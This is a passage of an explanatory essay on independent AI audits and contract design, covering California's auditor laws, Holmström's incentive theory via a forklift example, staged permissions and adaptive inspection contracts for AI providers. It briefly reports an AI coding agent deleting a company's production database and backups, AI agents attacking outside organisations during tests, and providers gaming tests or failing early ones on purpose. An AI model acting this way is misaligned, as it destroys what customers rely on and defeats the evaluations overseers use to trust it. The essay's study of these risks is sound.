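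Funding from other sources reduces this dependence, though it can bring other interests with it. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits of leading AI models. It had raised $7.5 million from donors that included employees of AI companies and a firm that underwrites AI risks. The firm's donation is one of several signs that insurers may come to sponsor safety standards. Brundage and more than 30 other researchers have proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 roughly matches today's limited outside testing, and Level 4 would be strong enough to support a treaty between countries. A buyer could learn more from an audit's level than from knowing only that someone had audited the model.

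After AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests in 2026, the heads of leading AI companies promised more independent evaluation. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see how carefully a company works from day to day, which a test of the finished model cannot show. But because the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it. Evaluators who work beside the engineers every day may also find it hard to report them, as at Boeing.

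According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to give several groups the same access their own safety staff have. They also wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. If several groups examine the same model, another group is more likely to contradict a lenient one.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in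 the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations" with state credentials.

Neither law requires AI companies to be audited, although an audit may help reduce a company's legal liability if its system causes harm. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that when audits are mandatory, organisations that undergo them only to satisfy the law tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes.

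Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state must now publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the registry by December 1, 2027. In the order, Newsom also asked for expert advice by November 16 on stronger measures, including auditors placed inside AI companies.

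Newsom released the experts' recommendations on November 18. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. CalMatters adds that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. The experts also suggested that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies would no longer hire their own.

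The Gujarat reform also used random assignment, but CalMatters does not list backchecks or pay for accuracy among the proposals. One proposal would fund public computing through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, which would make a thorough audit more expensive. None of the proposals is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

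### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating agencies

The California laws resemble a proposal that Gillian Hadfield, a member of the expert group, made in 2023 with Jack Clark of Anthropic. The AI governance nonprofit Fathom has promoted a similar plan. Under this approach, the government sets the outcomes AI systems must achieve and licenses private organisations to verify that they do. Developers who opt in choose a verifier and receive partial protection from liability. A verifier can lose its licence if its clients fall short of the government's standards. Supporters expect competition to make verifiers better at measuring safety, and Fathom's Andrew Freedman argues that the arrangement can separate technical facts from political choices.

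Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares the plan for government-approved AI verifiers to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans and paid rating agencies to certify how safe the packages were. If an analyst thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The agencies also had government approval, but any penalty for a bad rating was likely to come a decade later and be too small to threaten the firm. An agency that refused to take part would have lost customers immediately.

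Delay weakens a penalty even if it is certain to be large. Suppose the same certifier has a one-in-five chance of exposure, but ten years later. If it values each year's money at 90% of the previous year's, the loss counts for only about 35% as much. The certifier then has a reason to refuse the bad client only if that client's share is below 7%, instead of 20%, which would require at least 15 equal clients.

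Scholl's account appears to conflict with Lizzeri's finding that competition can make certifiers disclose everything. But certifiers in Lizzeri's theory can manipulate information only by choosing how much to reveal. Rating agencies could keep the same scale and apply it more leniently, which investors would find hard to detect. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the issuers of securities and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

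Buyers can also reward strict certifiers, but only if they want strictness. In a separate study, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into TÜV, whose inspections now include cars and medical devices. Its founders had a direct interest in safe boilers. By contrast, Scholl expects some buyers of AI to prefer lenient verifiers, because they would not bear the full cost of an accident.

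Koivula and Tlaie would keep private assessors but stop developers from choosing and paying them. AI companies would pay perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They estimate this would cost a leading company between $10 million and $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

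Scholl acknowledges that random assignment was part of the solution people discussed for rating agencies, but objects that it removes the competition that is supposed to make AI verifiers improve. The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to keep some of that incentive, since auditors there could not compete for plants but could still earn more by being accurate. A state that assigned AI audits could do something similar by having a second team repeat a random sample of them and paying the first team according to how well its findings held up. The second team could confirm many of the test results, but the first team's pay would not reflect dangerous behaviour that appears only in situations neither team tried.

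## How contract terms should change after a check

A test result gives a supplier a reason to take care only if something depends on it. In Gujarat, the researchers paid auditors more when a second set of measurements agreed with theirs. A buyer can similarly write a contract that makes the price, a bonus or the machine's permitted uses depend on what a check finds. The buyer then has to decide which results should change the terms, and by how much.

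### Which results should affect pay

Suppose a warehouse can test its forklifts on delivery, and its contract with the supplier already depends on whether they have a serious failure during the year. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, concluded that adding a signal such as the test result to the contract can make both sides better off if and only if the signal carries information about the agent's conduct that the outcome does not. This result is now known as the informativeness principle.

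In symbols, let *x* be the outcome, *y* the additional signal and *a* the agent's conduct. The signal is worthless when the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together splits into two factors:

*f*(*x*, *y* | *a*) = *g*(*x* | *a*) × *h*(*y* | *x*)

The agent's conduct appears only in the first factor. Once the buyer knows the outcome, the probability of each value of *y* is the same whether or not the agent was careful, so tying the agent's pay to *y* would only add random variation.

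The forklift test adds information beyond the year's record. If luck in the test and luck during the year are independent, then among fleets with a clean year, 95% of the careful ones would also have passed the test, compared with 20% of the cursory ones. The length of a supplier's safety manual would not help distinguish careful suppliers from careless ones if both write equally long manuals.

A signal can also help by revealing how lucky the agent was. Holmström describes a repairer whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running, but the machine may break down because of a component he does not control. If the owner can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairer more when the fault was outside his control. The forklift equivalent is a log that records whether the fleet stopped because of its own software or because the warehouse's wireless network went down.

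Holmström proved that even a very noisy signal has some value if it is free to collect and use. The buyer can tie pay to the signal so slightly that the extra risk is negligible but the agent still has a little more reason to work. The proof does not show how large this value is, so a weak test may cost more than it is worth. Holmström also notes that an informative signal may not help if the parties have already limited themselves to a simple type of contract, such as a fixed price per pallet.

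### The condition for the best contract

Holmström also worked out how pay should vary with the results. For a principal who cares only about average sums of money, the best contract satisfies this condition after every result:

1/*u*′(*w*) = *λ* + *μ* × *f*ₐ/*f*

- *w* is the agent's pay after that result, and *u*′(*w*) is the value the agent places on one more dollar at that level of pay. A risk-averse agent values an extra dollar less when it already has more, so the left side rises with pay. A larger right side therefore means higher pay.
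- *λ* is the same for every result. It sets the general level of pay high enough for the agent to accept the contract.
- *f* is the probability of the result when the agent works as the contract intends, and *f*ₐ is the rate at which that probability rises with a little more effort. The ratio *f*ₐ/*f* is positive for results that effort makes more likely and negative for results that it makes less likely.
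- *μ* measures how much the principal would gain if it were slightly easier to motivate the agent. If the principal could see the effort, *μ* would be zero and pay would be the same after every result. Holmström proved that *μ* is positive when effort is hidden.

*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), gives a version for an agent with only two options, such as careful and cursory engineering. The ratio *f*ₐ/*f* then becomes 1 − 1/*LR*, where *LR* is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under careful work divided by its probability under cursory work. Pay therefore depends on the result only through this likelihood ratio.

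The table applies this to the forklift supplier. The last column assumes that the supplier is risk-averse, with average pay of 100 and logarithmic utility, so losing a given percentage of its pay is equally bad for it at any pay level. It also assumes that careful engineering is as bad for the supplier as losing a fifth of its pay.

| Result | Probability if careful | Probability if cursory | Likelihood ratio | Pay |
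|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes test, clean year | 0.855 | 0.12 | 7.1 | 100.6 |
| Passes test, serious failure | 0.095 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 100.1 |
| Fails test, clean year | 0.045 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 93.1 |
| Fails test, serious failure | 0.005 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 55.1 |

With logarithmic utility, 1/*u*′(*w*) is *w*, so *λ* is 100 and *μ* is about 0.71. The supplier loses nearly half its pay when the fleet fails the test and later has a serious failure, which happens to a careful supplier one time in 200. A supplier whose fleet passes the test but later has a serious failure still earns slightly more than average, because the pass is stronger evidence of care than the failure is of carelessness.

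Without the test, the supplier would have to receive about 105.5 after a clean year and 50.2 after a failure. A careful supplier would receive the lower amount one year in ten, and would want about 2% more pay on average to accept that risk, compared with about 0.1% more with the test.

Holmström points out that a principal like the warehouse has nothing left to infer about the supplier's conduct, even though the condition resembles a statistician's inference. The contract has already made care worthwhile, so if the forklifts fail, the warehouse can conclude that the supplier was unlucky and may want to waive the penalty. But a supplier that expected this would skimp on care, so the warehouse has to set the consequences in advance and stick to them.

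### A supplier that cannot pay a fine

Many suppliers of new technology are young companies with few assets. Suppose the forklift supplier does not mind risk, and the warehouse can withhold pay but cannot fine it. The cheapest contract then pays a single bonus after the result with the highest likelihood ratio, and nothing otherwise.

Let *c* be the cost of care, and let the result that earns the bonus have probability *p* after careful work and *q* after cursory work. A bonus *b* makes careful work worthwhile if *pb* − *c* is at least *qb*, so the smallest sufficient bonus is *c*/(*p* − *q*). A careful supplier receives it with probability *p*, so the least expected pay that secures care is

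*c* × *p*/(*p* − *q*) = *c*/(1 − 1/*LR*)

With *c* at 20, the warehouse's options are:

| The bonus depends on | Likelihood ratio | Bonus | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean year | 1.5 | 66.7 | 60 |
| Passing the test | 4.75 | 26.7 | 25.3 |
| Both | 7.1 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Both, when the supplier can game the test | 2.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 |

If the warehouse could observe the engineering, it would pay 20. Anything above that is rent, which is 40 when pay depends only on the year's record and 3.3 when it also depends on an honest test. The test lowers expected pay from 60 to 23.3, so it is worth up to 36.7 to the warehouse, and the full amount only if the warehouse can bargain the supplier down to the minimum in both cases.

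The warehouse should pay no bonus, not even a reduced one, to a supplier whose fleet passes the test and then has a serious failure. The likelihood ratio of that combination is only 1.2, so cursory suppliers would collect a reduced bonus almost as often as careful ones. The bonus would raise expected pay while adding very little incentive.

The last row uses the earlier case in which a supplier tunes a cursory fleet to the test course, raising its chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.6. Adding the test still saves the warehouse 25.5, but only if the warehouse anticipates the tuning. If it expects an honest test and sets the bonus at 27.2, a supplier earns 9.8 on average from a tuned cursory fleet but only 3.3 from a careful one, after paying for the engineering. The warehouse therefore gets a cursory fleet and ends up with about 170 on average, instead of the 247 it expected. A bonus of 40.4 would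 leave it with about 235 whether or not the supplier can tune the fleet. If tuning is free, the larger bonus is better whenever the chance of tuning is above about 15%.

Gaming can also harm work that the contract does not measure. In his lecture, Holmström describes how Wells Fargo, a bank, pushed branch managers to sell more products to existing customers. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties. A large bonus for pallets moved per hour could similarly lead a forklift supplier to neglect the safety of people on foot, which is harder to measure. Holmström's analysis suggests that the warehouse could protect safety both by paying less for speed and by paying more for the aspects of safety it can measure.

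### A supplier that dislikes risk

When a risk-averse supplier can vary its effort, its pay should depend more on measured output if the measurement is more accurate. In Holmström and Paul Milgrom's standard model, measured output equals effort plus random noise with variance *σ*², and the supplier receives a fixed sum plus a share *s* of that output.

The supplier increases its effort until one more unit costs as much as the share it would earn. If *c* now stands for the slope of that marginal cost, the supplier's effort is *s*/*c*. The buyer also has to compensate it for risk, which costs ½ × *r* × *s*² × *σ*², where *r* measures the supplier's aversion to risk. The two sides together gain most when the share is

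*s* = 1/(1 + *r* × *c* × *σ*²)

If *r* × *c* × *σ*² equals 1, the best share is one half. A measure with half the variance raises it to two thirds, and one with a quarter of the variance raises it to four fifths. In the limited-liability example, by contrast, adding the test reduced the bonus from 66.7 to 27.2.

A more accurate check can call for stronger incentives or a smaller bonus, depending on why incentives are expensive. A risk-averse supplier wants compensation for uncertain pay, so a more accurate measure makes strong incentives cheaper and the buyer uses more of them. The forklift supplier does not mind uncertainty, but because it cannot pay a fine, it collects rent, meaning pay above the minimum it would accept. A better test lets the warehouse secure the same care with a smaller bonus. The forklift supplier also has only two levels of effort, so once it is careful, the warehouse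 cannot get more effort by paying more.

A buyer that gets a better test therefore has to consider what kind of supplier it has. A family firm whose owners have all their savings in the business may mainly fear the risk. A start-up whose investors hold many other companies may readily accept the risk but be unable to pay a fine.

### When a test adds nothing

If the supplier doesn't mind risk and the warehouse can fine it, the warehouse could pay 26.7 after a clean year and charge 40 after a serious failure. The supplier would then lose 66.7 from a failure, just enough to make careful work worthwhile. Its average pay is 0.9 × 26.7 − 0.1 × 40, or 20, so it earns no rent. The warehouse could not do better even by watching the engineers all day, so the test has no value as a way to secure care.

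Harris and Raviv (1979) proved that monitoring a risk-neutral agent's conduct brings no gain. Yoo and Giannetti, in *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability*, apply the same logic to a user who pays a developer to align an AI system with ethical goals. In their contract, the developer receives the whole measurable benefit of the system and pays the user a fixed sum. The developer then bears the full gain or loss from its effort, so it works as hard as it would if the user could observe that effort.

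In the forklift example, the supplier would then receive the 300 from a clean year but pay the warehouse a fixed 250. After a bad year, it would receive nothing and still owe 250. Yoo and Giannetti's model has no limit on such losses, but real suppliers can go bankrupt, and their contracts usually cap what they owe.

In its guide *Agentic AI contracts*, the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers warns that when an AI agent can do serious harm in seconds, a liability cap set at a multiple of the contract price may have no relation to what the customer can lose. The guide gives the example of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder said that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups. PocketOS had to rely on a three-month-old backup and reconstruct the missing data from sources such as emails and calendars.

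A deposit can take the place of a fine. If the forklift supplier puts up 40 and forfeits it after a serious failure, the warehouse again needs no test. If the supplier can afford a deposit of only 10, expected pay is 50 without the test and 20 with it, so the test is worth 30. California applies a similar idea to self-driving vehicles. The California DMV's new rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a manufacturer to show that it can pay damages through insurance, a surety bond or its own funds. Insurance protects victims, but it passes part of the loss to the insurer, which then has its own reason to check the manufacturer.

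Holmström adds that the principal loses nothing by being unable to observe the agent's effort if some bad result never occurs when the agent works properly. The principal can attach a severe penalty to that result, and a careful agent will never pay it. For example, a contract could require the supplier to produce dated sensor recordings of 500 test runs among people on foot, or else refund most of the price. A careful supplier would have these and so would not owe the refund. This works only if a careless supplier cannot easily forge the recordings.

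### Warranties as evidence of quality

So far, the warehouse has been unable to observe the supplier's conduct, but it may also be choosing between finished designs. Suppose one supplier's fleets have a serious failure in 10% of years and another's in 40%. Each supplier knows its own rate and cannot change it, but the warehouse does not know which supplier has which rate. A supplier can offer a warranty that pays *W* after a serious failure, and fleets with the warranty sell for 30 more than fleets without it.

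The warranty costs the better supplier 0.1*W* on average, so that supplier gains by offering it if *W* is below 300. It costs the worse supplier 0.4*W*, so that supplier gains only if *W* is below 75. Between 75 and 300, only the better supplier offers the warranty, and the warehouse can identify it without testing. With *W* at 100, the better supplier gains 20 by offering the warranty, while the worse one would lose 10. If *W* were only 50, both would offer it, and the warehouse couldn't tell from the warranty which supplier was better.

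A large warranty works only if the supplier can pay it. If a supplier with a failure rate of 40% would go bankrupt after paying 50, a warranty for 200 costs it only 20 on average, so it can collect the extra 30 and look as reliable as its competitor. A buyer should therefore ask who guarantees the warranty, or have the supplier set the money aside.

If a credible test shows which design is better, the warehouse no longer needs a warranty as a signal of quality and can base the price on the test result instead. Suppose half of all designs are good, so that a fleet is worth 225 on average, and good and bad designs pass with the same probabilities as careful and cursory fleets did. The fleet's expected value rises to about 254 after a pass and falls to about 185 after a fail. Because this test makes mistakes, a warranty can still add information. A supplier whose good fleet failed the test could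 offer a large warranty to show that it still expects few failures.

But a warehouse that drops the warranty because the fleet passed may remove one of the supplier's reasons to take care later. Suppose the design is good, but careless updates would raise its failure rate from 0.1 to 0.4, and testing the updates carefully costs the supplier 20 a year. Under the warranty, careful testing saves the supplier 0.3*W*, so it is worthwhile if *W* is above 66.7, and a warranty of 100 would be enough. If the warehouse gave up the warranty in exchange for a lower price, the supplier would again earn more by skimping on these tests, however good the original test result was. The warehouse has to weigh this against the effect on its own staff, who have less reason to look after the machines under a warranty.

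### Price, bonus and retained payment

A buyer can hold back part of the price until the results are in, so it does not always have to add a bonus. Suppose the warehouse and the supplier have agreed on 220, as in the original example. The warehouse could pay about 194 on delivery and another 30 at the end of the year if the fleet passed the test and had no serious failure. A careful supplier would receive 220 on average and keep 200 after its engineering costs. A cursory supplier would keep about 198, so careful work is slightly more profitable.

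Without a test, the warehouse would have to hold back at least 66.7. With a test that the supplier might game, the warehouse would have to hold back at least 40.4. A good test leaves the supplier with less money tied up for a year, which may matter a great deal to a small company with engineers to pay. It does not lower the price, because at a price this high the supplier already earns more than the minimum needed to make it take care.

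The warehouse also has a conflict of interest if it holds the money, because it gains by declaring a failure. A third party could hold the retained sum instead, and the contract could define a serious failure as an event shown in the machine's records, such as contact with a person above a stated speed. For AI agents, Lander & Rogers advise customers to require detailed logs of actions and reasoning steps, and the right to audit them, if possible while the system is running.

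All-or-nothing payments can also remove incentives too early. If the forklifts have a serious failure in February, the supplier loses the retained payment, which then gives it no reason to support the fleet carefully for the rest of the year. In his lecture, Holmström describes the same problem with a salesperson who postpones sales to the next month after meeting the monthly target or losing hope of meeting it. The warehouse could preserve an incentive by paying for support separately or by keeping a warranty that covers every failure.

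Delivery tests should cover what the system must refuse to do as well as what it must do. Lander & Rogers recommend making "negative testing" a condition of acceptance for AI agents. The customer gives the software improper instructions, such as to delete data without human approval, and accepts the software only if it refuses. The contract would also list prohibited actions, including changes to security settings and audit logs. A warehouse could order an automated forklift into an aisle it has reserved for people on foot, and withhold acceptance if the forklift goes in.

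Lander & Rogers doubt that suppliers will accept liability for everything an AI agent does, but they expect some to accept liability for failing to monitor, test and recalibrate it on schedule. If the contract requires a monthly test, the customer can ask for the results and claim damages if there are none. The supplier could still run the test badly, so this protects the customer less than tying payment to the system's performance.

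### Re-testing after updates

To give a supplier a reason to test later updates carefully, the contract has to make some payment depend on the result of a new test after each update. Suppose careful testing costs the supplier 4 per update, and the warehouse's course again passes 95% of carefully tested updates and 20% of carelessly tested ones. Careful testing then raises the chance of passing by 75 percentage points, so the supplier needs at least 4/0.75, or about 5.3, at stake each time. A warehouse that pays a yearly support fee could hold back 6 after each update until the fleet passes the course again.

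The supplier also has to tell the warehouse when it changes the system. Lander & Rogers suggest that when a supplier can update an AI agent remotely, the contract should require advance written notice, the customer's consent for changes above a certain threshold, and a return to the old version after any unapproved change. Returning to the old version limits the harm from a bad update and stops the supplier from forcing a change on the customer by installing it first.

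A customer may connect an AI agent to a new database or let it use another program, and the agent can then do damage that nobody tested for, even if its code hasn't changed. Lander & Rogers suggests that the contract treat the list of tools and permissions as a controlled part of the system, so that a named person, such as the head of information security, has to approve any addition in writing.

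California's rules for self-driving vehicles work in a similar way. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists seven kinds of change that require an amended permit, including a different level of automation and different days of operation. To amend a commercial permit, the California DMV rules require an updated safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. They also require at least 25,000 more test miles, or 250,000 for a heavy truck, which is half the distance required in the testing phase just before the first commercial permit. Covington advises manufacturers to allow time for this when planning changes.

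A re-testing clause can do harm if it makes useful updates too expensive. A supplier that has found a dangerous fault should not have to wait three months to correct it. The warehouse could allow an urgent repair at once and restrict the forklifts to aisles without people on foot until the fleet passes the test again.

### Permissions that widen by stages

A buyer or regulator can also respond to good results by letting a system do more. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that California requires makers of self-driving vehicles to earn their permits in "three ascending steps". The makers first test with a safety driver behind the wheel, then test without a driver, and then apply to offer the vehicles commercially.

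According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), each testing phase lasts at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 miles for heavy trucks. A truck maker can drive most of its miles in other states, but Covington says at least 200,000 of its million total miles must be in California. The department also reviews the safety case, and it must be satisfied that the vehicles do not pose an "unreasonable risk" before it grants a commercial permit. Covington notes that the rules do not define this term.

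Sidley says that California will be the only state to require a specific number of test miles. Statistical research such as Kalra and Paddock's suggests that the required distances are far too short to demonstrate safety. Human drivers in Los Angeles have 0.15 serious crashes per million miles. A driverless car with the same crash rate would complete 50,000 miles without a serious crash 99% of the time, and one with ten times that rate would do so 93% of the time. A clean record is therefore only about 1.07 times as likely for the safer car as for the more dangerous one. Over 500,000 miles, it would be about twice as likely.

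Test miles are more useful for finding common faults than rare ones. A car that stops dead in traffic once every 5,000 miles would probably do so about ten times in a 50,000-mile phase. The new rules require manufacturers to report system failures, stuck vehicles and hard braking, so the department can learn from a phase even if there are no crashes. Very rare dangerous faults may still appear only after commercial service begins.

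Staged permission also limits the damage while the evidence is weak. The warehouse could first run its forklifts at night with nobody on foot, then during the day with an employee watching, and finally without supervision. It would learn little about the engineering from three clean months, since a carefully engineered fleet would achieve them about 97% of the time and a cursorily engineered one 88%. But if the fleet was badly engineered, its first serious failure might crush a pallet instead of a person. The supplier also has a reason to work carefully if it earns more at each stage and must pass another test to reach it.

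This approach is especially useful for AI agents, which Kolt warns may act too fast for monitoring and penalties to work. The customer can still decide what an agent can access. An agent that starts with read-only access to a database cannot delete the records, however badly its supplier tested it. The customer can let it edit a copy after it passes its first tests, and the live records after that.

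Permissions also need to be easy to reduce. California's DMV can now limit a manufacturer's fleet size, operating area, speed or use in bad weather when public safety requires it. A regulator may hesitate to shut down a whole taxi service over one doubtful incident, and a company that expects this hesitation has less reason to be careful. The DMV could more readily halve the fleet or keep the cars off the road in fog until the company corrects the fault. A warehouse can include similar limits in its contract, for example that a forklift fleet that fails a re-test returns to night work until it passes.

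## When to pay for a closer inspection

The forklift test saved the warehouse up to 36.7 when the supplier could not pay a fine, so it was worth buying at a price of 10 but not at 40. The warehouse can do better than always or never testing by first checking free evidence, such as the fleet's record for the year, and paying for a test only after certain results.

### Checking only after some results

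*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a firm whose earnings only its owner can see. An investor can learn them only through a costly audit. If the repayment depended on unaudited earnings, the owner would always report the figure with the lowest payment. So the repayment must be the same whenever there is no audit, and an audit must lead to a lower payment, because otherwise the owner would never ask for one.

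Townsend showed that, under certain conditions, the best contract with a fixed audit rule calls for an audit only when earnings fall below some level. With ordinary debt, for example, the firm repays a fixed sum, and creditors examine its books only if it defaults. Similarly, when an insurance policy has a deductible, nobody investigates losses too small to claim.

Auditing a random share of bad reports can be cheaper than auditing all of them. Suppose a firm earns 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and owes 60 after a good year and 30 after a bad one. An owner who reports a bad year after a good one keeps 70 instead of 40. If an owner caught lying loses everything, auditing 43% of the bad reports is enough to make lying unprofitable. Townsend proved that random audits can beat fixed ones and called this "a major criticism" of the fixed scheme.

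In Townsend's model, the owner can lie about earnings but cannot change them, so audits do not affect how hard anyone works. *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies* (Dye, 1986) considers a principal who sees the agent's output and can then pay for more information about the agent's conduct. It finds that, in a variety of settings, the principal should investigate if and only if output falls below a critical level. *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard* lets the principal choose how much to spend on monitoring, and finds that the best amount falls as the observed outcome improves.

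The forklift example shows when this advice holds. Suppose the warehouse can wait until the end of the year and then run the test at a cost of 10, with the same pass rates as before. The table shows how much the warehouse loses by not being able to see the engineering. This loss is the extra pay it has to offer a careful supplier plus the average cost of the tests.

| When the warehouse tests | Supplier that cannot pay a fine | Supplier that dislikes risk |
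|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 2.1 |
| Every year | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Only after a clean year | 12.3 | 9.4 |
| Only after a serious failure | 41 | 1.1 |

Dye's rule of testing after a failure is best with the risk-averse supplier. A careful supplier mainly worries about a large pay cut after an unlucky failure, and the test shows whether the failure was probably bad luck. The warehouse needs the test in only one year out of ten. With the supplier that cannot pay a fine, the warehouse should test after clean years instead. This supplier already gets nothing after a failure, so a test then could not reduce its pay. A test after a clean year is useful because the warehouse is about to pay the bonus, and a cursory fleet also has a 60% chance of a clean year.

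A buyer may also be able to collect evidence gradually. In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, by Georgiadis and Szentes, the principal buys signals of the agent's effort one at a time. Under certain conditions, the principal should stop once the evidence reaches either an upper or a lower threshold, and pay a base wage plus a single fixed bonus.

### Two levels of evaluation for AI services

Saig and colleagues apply this approach to a customer who buys text or code from an AI provider and cannot see which model produced it. The provider chooses among several models, and the better ones usually cost more to run. The customer first gets a free but crude signal of quality, such as the length of an answer, and can then pay for a closer evaluation, such as a human judgement.

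An adaptive contract sets in advance which first signals trigger a closer evaluation and how much the customer will pay after each possible result. Payments cannot be negative, so the provider has limited liability. The customer wants the contract that leaves it the most money after paying both the provider and the evaluator.

Sometimes the customer gains nothing from any contract that gets the provider to use the better model. Saig and colleagues give an example with two models. The worse one costs nothing to run and produces nothing of value, while the better one costs 1 and produces output worth 2. The free signal is the same for both, so the customer can only tell which model was used by paying 1 for an inspection. Using the better model would create a gain of 1, but the customer would have to pay 1 to the provider and 1 for the inspection, which together equal the full value of the output.

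This cannot happen in the standard model without inspections, where the customer can observe the outcome and always keep some of the gain by paying the provider only a share. In the forklift example, careful engineering is worth 70 more than cursory engineering after costs. If an inspection cost 70 and were the only evidence of care, the warehouse would do just as well to accept a fleet with cursory engineering.

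Even when a good adaptive contract exists, it can be hard to find. Once the customer has decided which signals to inspect, standard methods quickly find the cheapest payments. But each signal can be inspected or not, so 10 signals allow 1,024 inspection rules and 50 allow more than a million billion.

Saig and colleagues found two cases where a computer can avoid this search. In the first, the provider chooses from a small, fixed number of models, so the customer never needs to inspect more signals than there are models. In the second, the two evaluations are independent, such as tests on two random samples of tasks, and the customer wants the most expensive model. Both results assume that higher scores are relatively more likely from more expensive models.

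Without such structure, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even getting within a constant factor of the best result is NP-hard. Suppose a forklift supplier could skimp in hundreds of ways, each visible in two of its engineering records, and the warehouse has to pay for every record it examines. The warehouse wants the smallest set of records that would expose every kind of skimping. This is the vertex cover problem, and Saig and colleagues' proof relies on its difficulty. But a buyer with only three or four possible first signals can try every rule.

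### Simulations with answers and code

Saig and colleagues first tested adaptive contracts on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with answers from many models. Their simulated provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The customer could check for free whether an answer had at least 250 characters, or pay $0.30 to have a person compare it with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers assumed that an answer was worth $2 to the customer if it won the comparison and nothing otherwise.

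Under the best contract, the customer inspects only short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that wins. It pays $0.03 for every long answer. Paying for long answers helps deter the provider from using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gives short answers about twice as often as GPT-4o. The provider uses GPT-4o, and the customer gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best fixed scheme.

The provider earns about five cents per answer, while running GPT-4o costs it about half a cent. The customer still gains because GPT-4o's answers are worth $1.08 on average, compared with $0.88 for GPT-4o mini's. Without selective inspection, the customer's best option would be a cheaper model. An adaptive contract can therefore benefit both sides, although a cheap and accurate inspection can take away nearly all of the provider's rent.

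The 14% depends on the choice of prompts. When Saig and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times, the adaptive contract did strictly better in about 90% of cases, with gains mostly between 1.5% and 21%. It can never do worse when the customer knows how each model performs, because a fixed scheme is a special case of an adaptive one. The adaptive contract kept some advantage when inspection costs were raised or lowered by a factor of up to five.

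A real provider could exploit this contract by shortening its answers. The contract pays about $0.22 on average for a short GPT-4o answer but $0.03 for a long one, so the provider would gain if enough of the shortened answers still won. The customer would then pay for many more inspections. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that providers may manipulate length, but in their analysis a provider can only choose which model to use, not change how it writes.

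The second simulation used SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests models' fixes for real software bugs. The customer first checks the provider's model on two tasks and can then pay to check it on eight more. The customer wants GPT-5, which succeeds on 65% of tasks and costs the provider 140 to run. GPT-5 mini succeeds on 60% and costs 18, so the provider is tempted to use it instead.

As the cost of each test rises, the customer should first inspect after two successes, then after two failures, and finally not at all. Saig and colleagues publish enough data to calculate what each rule involves:

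| Inspection rule | When the customer pays | Average payment | Average number of extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two successes | All ten tests succeed | 216 | 3.4 |
| After two failures | The first two fail and the next eight succeed | 379 | 1.0 |
| Never | Both first tests succeed | 797 | 0 |

The rule changes when a test costs about 68, and again when it costs about 427. Inspecting after two failures is cheaper than inspecting after two successes because GPT-5 fails both of the first two tests only 12% of the time.

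The middle contract strangely pays nothing for two early successes but about 97,000 if eight successes follow two failures. In theory this works because the second sequence is 1.48 times as likely with GPT-5 as with GPT-5 mini, while two early successes are only 1.18 times as likely. Saig and colleagues argue that coding tests are hard to game because a program must be correct to pass, but a provider could easily fail the first two tests on purpose.

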